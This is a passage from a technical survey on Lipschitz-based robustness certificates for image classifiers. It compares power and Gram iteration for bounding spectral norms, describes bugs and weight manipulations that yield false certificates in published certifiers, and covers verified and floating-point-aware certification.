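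The complaint about small radii is hard to dismiss on ImageNet. A 224 × 224 photograph has 150,528 colour values, each stored in whole brightness steps. At a radius of 36/255, an attacker can change at most 1,296 of them by one step each, which is less than 1%. Even at a radius of 1, the limit is 65,025 values, and LipNeXt certifies only 22.4% of images at that radius.

The argument about tampering is weaker. If an incoming image has a certified radius of 0.5 and an attacker has moved it by less than that, the attack did not change the prediction. The certificate does not guarantee that the prediction is correct, and it does not rule out a successful attack if the attacker made a larger change.

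Cullen and colleagues accept that partial protection is better than none, but argue that the word "guarantee" may lead users to neglect other defences. Their objection is to how people present certificates rather than to the mathematics, and stating the norm and radius with every certificate would address part of it.

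## Whether the computed bound is really an upper bound

A certificate is valid only if K is at least as large as the true Lipschitz constant. If K is 10% too small, the certified radius is 11% too large, and inputs in the extra region may have a different prediction. This matters in practice because the usual method for computing spectral norms approaches the true value from below.

### Power iteration

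The power method, also called power iteration, estimates the spectral norm of a matrix W in four steps:

1. Choose a random vector v.
2. Multiply v by W and then by the transpose of W.
3. Rescale the result to length 1 and use it as the new v.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a chosen number of times, then return the length of Wv.

Each round multiplies the part of v along every singular direction by the square of that direction's singular value, so the direction W stretches most gradually comes to dominate. W stretches no vector by a factor greater than its spectral norm, so any v gives a value at or below the norm, and equals it only if v points exactly in the direction W stretches most.

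Suppose W is diagonal with entries 3 and 2.9, so its norm is 3, and power iteration starts with v in the direction (0.01, 1), almost perpendicular to the top singular vector (1, 0). Each round multiplies the first entry of v by 9 and the second by 8.41, so the ratio of the first to the second grows by only 7%. After ten rounds the estimate is 2.90004. Stopping once the estimate settles would not help, because the estimate rises by only 0.00003 over those ten rounds.

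With output weights (1, 0) after this layer, a network computes the score f(x) = 3x₁. At x = (1, 0) the score is 3 and the decision boundary is 1 away. Dividing 3 by the ten-round estimate gives a radius of 1.034, but the input (−0.03, 0) is 1.03 away and has a negative score. With ten such layers the errors would multiply, and the radius would be 40% too large.

### Gram iteration

*Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* (Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues, 2023) proposes a method that approaches the norm from above. The method replaces W with WᵀW, which squares every singular value, and repeats this step on the result. It then computes the Frobenius norm of the final matrix and takes the square root once for each replacement. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, so it is never smaller than the largest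 of them. Repeated squaring makes the largest singular value dominate the sum. The next table compares the two methods on the example.

| Rounds | Power iteration | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.900 | 4.173 |
| 1 | 2.900 | 3.510 |
| 3 | 2.900 | 3.087 |
| 5 | 2.900 | 3.005 |
| 7 | 2.900 | 3.000002 |
| 50 | 2.908 | – |
| 100 | 2.999 | – |

On 100 random matrices of size 2,000 × 1,000, Gram iteration always converged in fewer than 15 rounds. Power iteration needed at least 90 rounds and sometimes as many as 5,000, and its estimates were too low throughout. Each Gram round takes more computation because it multiplies whole matrices, but Delattre and colleagues still reached a given precision sooner with Gram iteration.

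A formula that bounds the norm from above can also fail to give an upper bound if a program evaluates it with power iteration. An earlier method for convolutions takes the smallest of four such bounds. For one layer of ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, the method returned 2.03, although a longer power iteration had reached 2.05.

For convolutions, Delattre and colleagues apply Gram iteration at each frequency, which assumes that the image wraps around at its edges. Most networks pad the edges with zeros instead, which can make the norm larger. On a signal of three values, the kernel (1, −1) has a norm of 1.73 with wrapping and 1.80 with zero padding. The wrapped norm on a slightly larger image is an upper bound for zero padding if the added margin is wide enough that the kernel cannot reach across it from one edge of the original image to the other.

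### Flaws in a published certifier

Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, examined the code that Leino and colleagues had released for GloRo, the method that adds a "cannot certify" class. Besides its reliance on power iteration, they found three flaws that produce false certificates:

- To avoid dividing by zero, the code added 10⁻⁹ to a vector's length before rescaling it. For a layer with a single weight of 10⁻⁵, the first round leaves a vector of length 10⁻¹⁰, which the code rescales to about 0.09 instead of 1. The vector keeps shrinking, and the resulting norm is about 6% too small.
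- If all the logits were equal, the code set the "cannot certify" logit to minus infinity and certified the input at every radius. Such an input lies exactly on the decision boundary. Tobler and colleagues found that gradient descent could produce one for each of their three image classifiers.
- With weights of around 10⁻³⁸, rounding made the computed Lipschitz constant zero, so every input received a certificate at every radius.

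Tobler and colleagues exploited the first flaw on an ordinary MNIST network with 98.45% accuracy. They repeatedly halved the weights of the second-to-last layer and doubled those of the last, which leaves the predictions and the true constant essentially unchanged but makes the computed constant far too small. The code then reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at a radius of 1.58, whereas Leino and colleagues' best network had certified 62.8%. Tobler and colleagues found successful attacks within that radius on 8,682 of the 10,000 test images.

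These flaws are most dangerous when the network comes from an untrusted source. On three networks that Tobler and colleagues trained normally, the original code overstated certified accuracy by at most 0.22 percentage points compared with a verified certifier. The flaws therefore probably had little effect on the published GloRo results.

### A certifier with a machine-checked proof

Tobler and colleagues wrote their certifier in Dafny, a programming language with a tool that checks proofs about the code. They proved that if the program certifies an output at radius ε, no input within ε of the original can receive a different class.

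The program uses exact fractions, so its own arithmetic involves no uncontrolled rounding. It bounds each layer's norm by Gram iteration. To keep the fractions short, it truncates matrix entries to 16 decimal places in each round, measures what it has discarded, and adds a bound on that error to the result. For square roots it uses Heron's method, which replaces a guess r for √x with the average of r and x/r. That average is never below √x, so stopping early still gives an upper bound. For √2, starting from 2, the next three guesses are 1.5, 1.4167 and 1.41422.

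The program then computes a constant for the difference between each pair of logits, as Tsuzuku and colleagues did, and uses these constants to certify predictions.

On MNIST at a radius of 0.3, the verified certified accuracy was 95.40%, and computing the constants took 17 minutes. On Fashion MNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothing, the accuracy was 79.54% at a radius of 0.25, and the constants took about 20 minutes to compute. On CIFAR-10 at the conventional radius, the accuracy was 35.95%, and the constants took 19 hours. The CIFAR-10 accuracy is low mainly because the network had only fully connected ReLU layers. Once the constants were known, certifying an output took about 8 milliseconds.

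*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* later cut the running time from 19 hours to 19.5 seconds. Its method computes the matrix products in ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, bounds their rounding error and adds that bound to the norm. The norms agree with those computed with exact fractions to within a few parts in a hundred billion.

Rounding errors in a certifier can make the certified radius too large. In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) found adversarial perturbations inside the computed radius even for linear classifiers, whose radius has an exact formula. On MNIST, their attacks succeeded on up to 23% of images when they measured the perturbation with ordinary rounded arithmetic, and less often when they bounded its true length. Subtracting a small fixed amount from every radius does not fix this, because the error depends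 on the network and the input. Jin and colleagues recommend interval arithmetic that rounds the ends of each range outward.

### Rounding in the network itself

The Dafny proof assumes that the network computes with exact real numbers, but deployed networks round after almost every operation. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* shows that a global bound is not always loose enough to make up for this rounding. For normally trained networks running in 32-bit arithmetic, a search found false certificates only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. It found none for test images at the standard radii.

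Someone who controls the weights can do much more harm. The paper adds one million to every unit in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and cancels the effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic, this hardly changes the predictions and leaves the Lipschitz constants the same. But 32-bit floating-point numbers near one million are 0.0625 apart, so rounding removes much of the detail in the units' values. The altered network still classified 98.33% of test images correctly, and the Dafny certifier certified 9,549 of the 10,000 at a radius of 0.3. For 24 of these, a search found another image within the radius that the network classified differently. Similar changes gave 204 false certificates on Fashion MNIST and 370 on CIFAR-10.

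No larger K can fix this, because a rounded function has no finite Lipschitz constant. Two almost identical inputs can fall on either side of a rounding step, and the output then jumps by a fixed amount. The paper therefore keeps the constant K of the exact network and requires, for each rival class,

computed margin > K · ε + E₁ + E₂.

Here K is the Lipschitz constant of the difference between the two logits. E₁ bounds the rounding error in the margin at the input x, and E₂ bounds it at every other input in the ball. The rule includes both because the computed margin may be too high at x and too low at the perturbed input. The method finds these bounds by following the error through the network. Each layer can multiply the incoming error by up to roughly the layer's spectral norm, and it adds new error in proportion to the size of the numbers it handles.

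The next table shows how much this stricter rule lowers certified accuracy. EMNIST-ByClass contains handwritten letters and digits in 62 classes, and its network has the same hidden layers as the CIFAR-10 one. For the last column, the certifier also runs each input through the network in 64-bit arithmetic, which gives tighter bounds on the error. All figures are certified accuracies in percent.

| Dataset | Rounding ignored | Rounding included | Included, with 64-bit measurements |
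|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40 | 95.17 | 95.31 |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.54 | 78.47 | 79.08 |
| EMNIST-ByClass | 75.37 | 74.54 | 75.01 |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95 | 16.96 | 27.52 |

The loss is large only on CIFAR-10. This is because the rounding terms grow with the norm of the input, while K · ε grows with the radius, and the norm of a CIFAR-10 image is about 200 times the radius, compared with about 35 times for an EMNIST image. In 16-bit arithmetic, the method certified nothing on any dataset.

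### Weights that are only nearly orthogonal

Networks with orthogonal layers have a global constant of 1 by design, so their certifiers usually do not compute K. The design guarantees this only in exact arithmetic. LipNeXt, for example, trains in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that stores numbers to only two or three significant digits. It regularly replaces its matrices with the nearest orthogonal ones, which should remove most of the accumulated error. But Hu and colleagues do not report how far the final matrices are from orthogonal, and Brau and colleagues point out that the constant depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline.

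Small deviations from orthogonality can matter in a deep network. A 32-block LipNeXt applies 96 orthogonal matrices in a row. If each had a norm of 1.001, the norm of their product could reach 1.10, which would make the certified radii 10% too large. The figure of 1.001 is only illustrative, and the true deviations may be far smaller.

Computing a norm from the weights during training can cause problems at low precision. Hu and colleagues found that LiResNet, which uses power iteration, occasionally overflowed in bfloat16, so they trained it in 32-bit arithmetic.

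One can check a finished matrix W directly, because its spectral norm is at most √(1 + η), where η is the Frobenius norm of WᵀW − I. Computing η takes one matrix product, whose rounding error one can also bound. Gram iteration is a poor choice here because it converges quickly only when one singular value is larger than the rest. For an orthogonal matrix of width 2,048, it still overestimates the norm by 0.09% after twelve rounds, which compounds to about 9% over 96 matrices.

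### One constant to check, or one for every input

A global constant is much easier to verify than a local one. An auditor can spend 19 hours on it, use exact fractions, or recompute it with a second program. Each certificate then takes only a few subtractions and comparisons, and the code for these is short enough to prove correct. However, a single wrong constant can invalidate every certificate, as the manipulated MNIST network showed.

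A local method requires a new calculation for every input, and each one must be correct. In Huang and colleagues' method, if rounding makes a neuron's range slightly too narrow, the program may delete a neuron that can vary. The method also runs power iteration for each image, so each certificate depends on that iteration converging. Gram iteration would remove that risk, but it would require several full matrix products per layer for every image.

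The floating-point rule would accept a local K, provided it is a true upper bound over the ball. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* uses global constants because they need to be computed only once. It also compares its certifier with GPUPoly, a tool that bounds the logits around each input with linear functions, as Fast-Lin does. With rounding ignored, GPUPoly certified 41.3% of CIFAR-10 images and the global method 36.0%. With 32-bit rounding included, GPUPoly certified 3.0% and the global method 27.5%, even though GPUPoly had a smaller region to cover and the comparison undercounted its rounding error. Including 64-bit rounding lowered neither percentage. GPUPoly's 32-bit drop comes from the way it adds up rounding errors at every product, so other local methods might do better.

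### What remains unverified

Even if K is correct, the proofs do not cover everything that runs. Tobler and colleagues assume a few standard facts about matrices without proof, and their certifier handles only fully connected ReLU networks without biases. A proof assistant has checked the theory behind the floating-point method, but the certifier for that method is about 2,000 lines of unverified Python. The exact-arithmetic part of this Python code gives the same results as the Dafny program on three networks.

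The theory also assumes that the hardware rounds each operation in the standard way, but graphics processors may combine several operations into one, and the machine-learning library TensorFlow replaces extremely small 32-bit numbers with zero. An extension of the theory covers this replacement, though without a machine-checked proof. Convolutions probably fit the theory with little change, but batch normalization and residual connections add rounding errors that it does not yet account for. The certifier has so far run only on fully connected networks, the largest with hidden layers of 1,024 units, and not on systems such as BRONet or LipNeXt.
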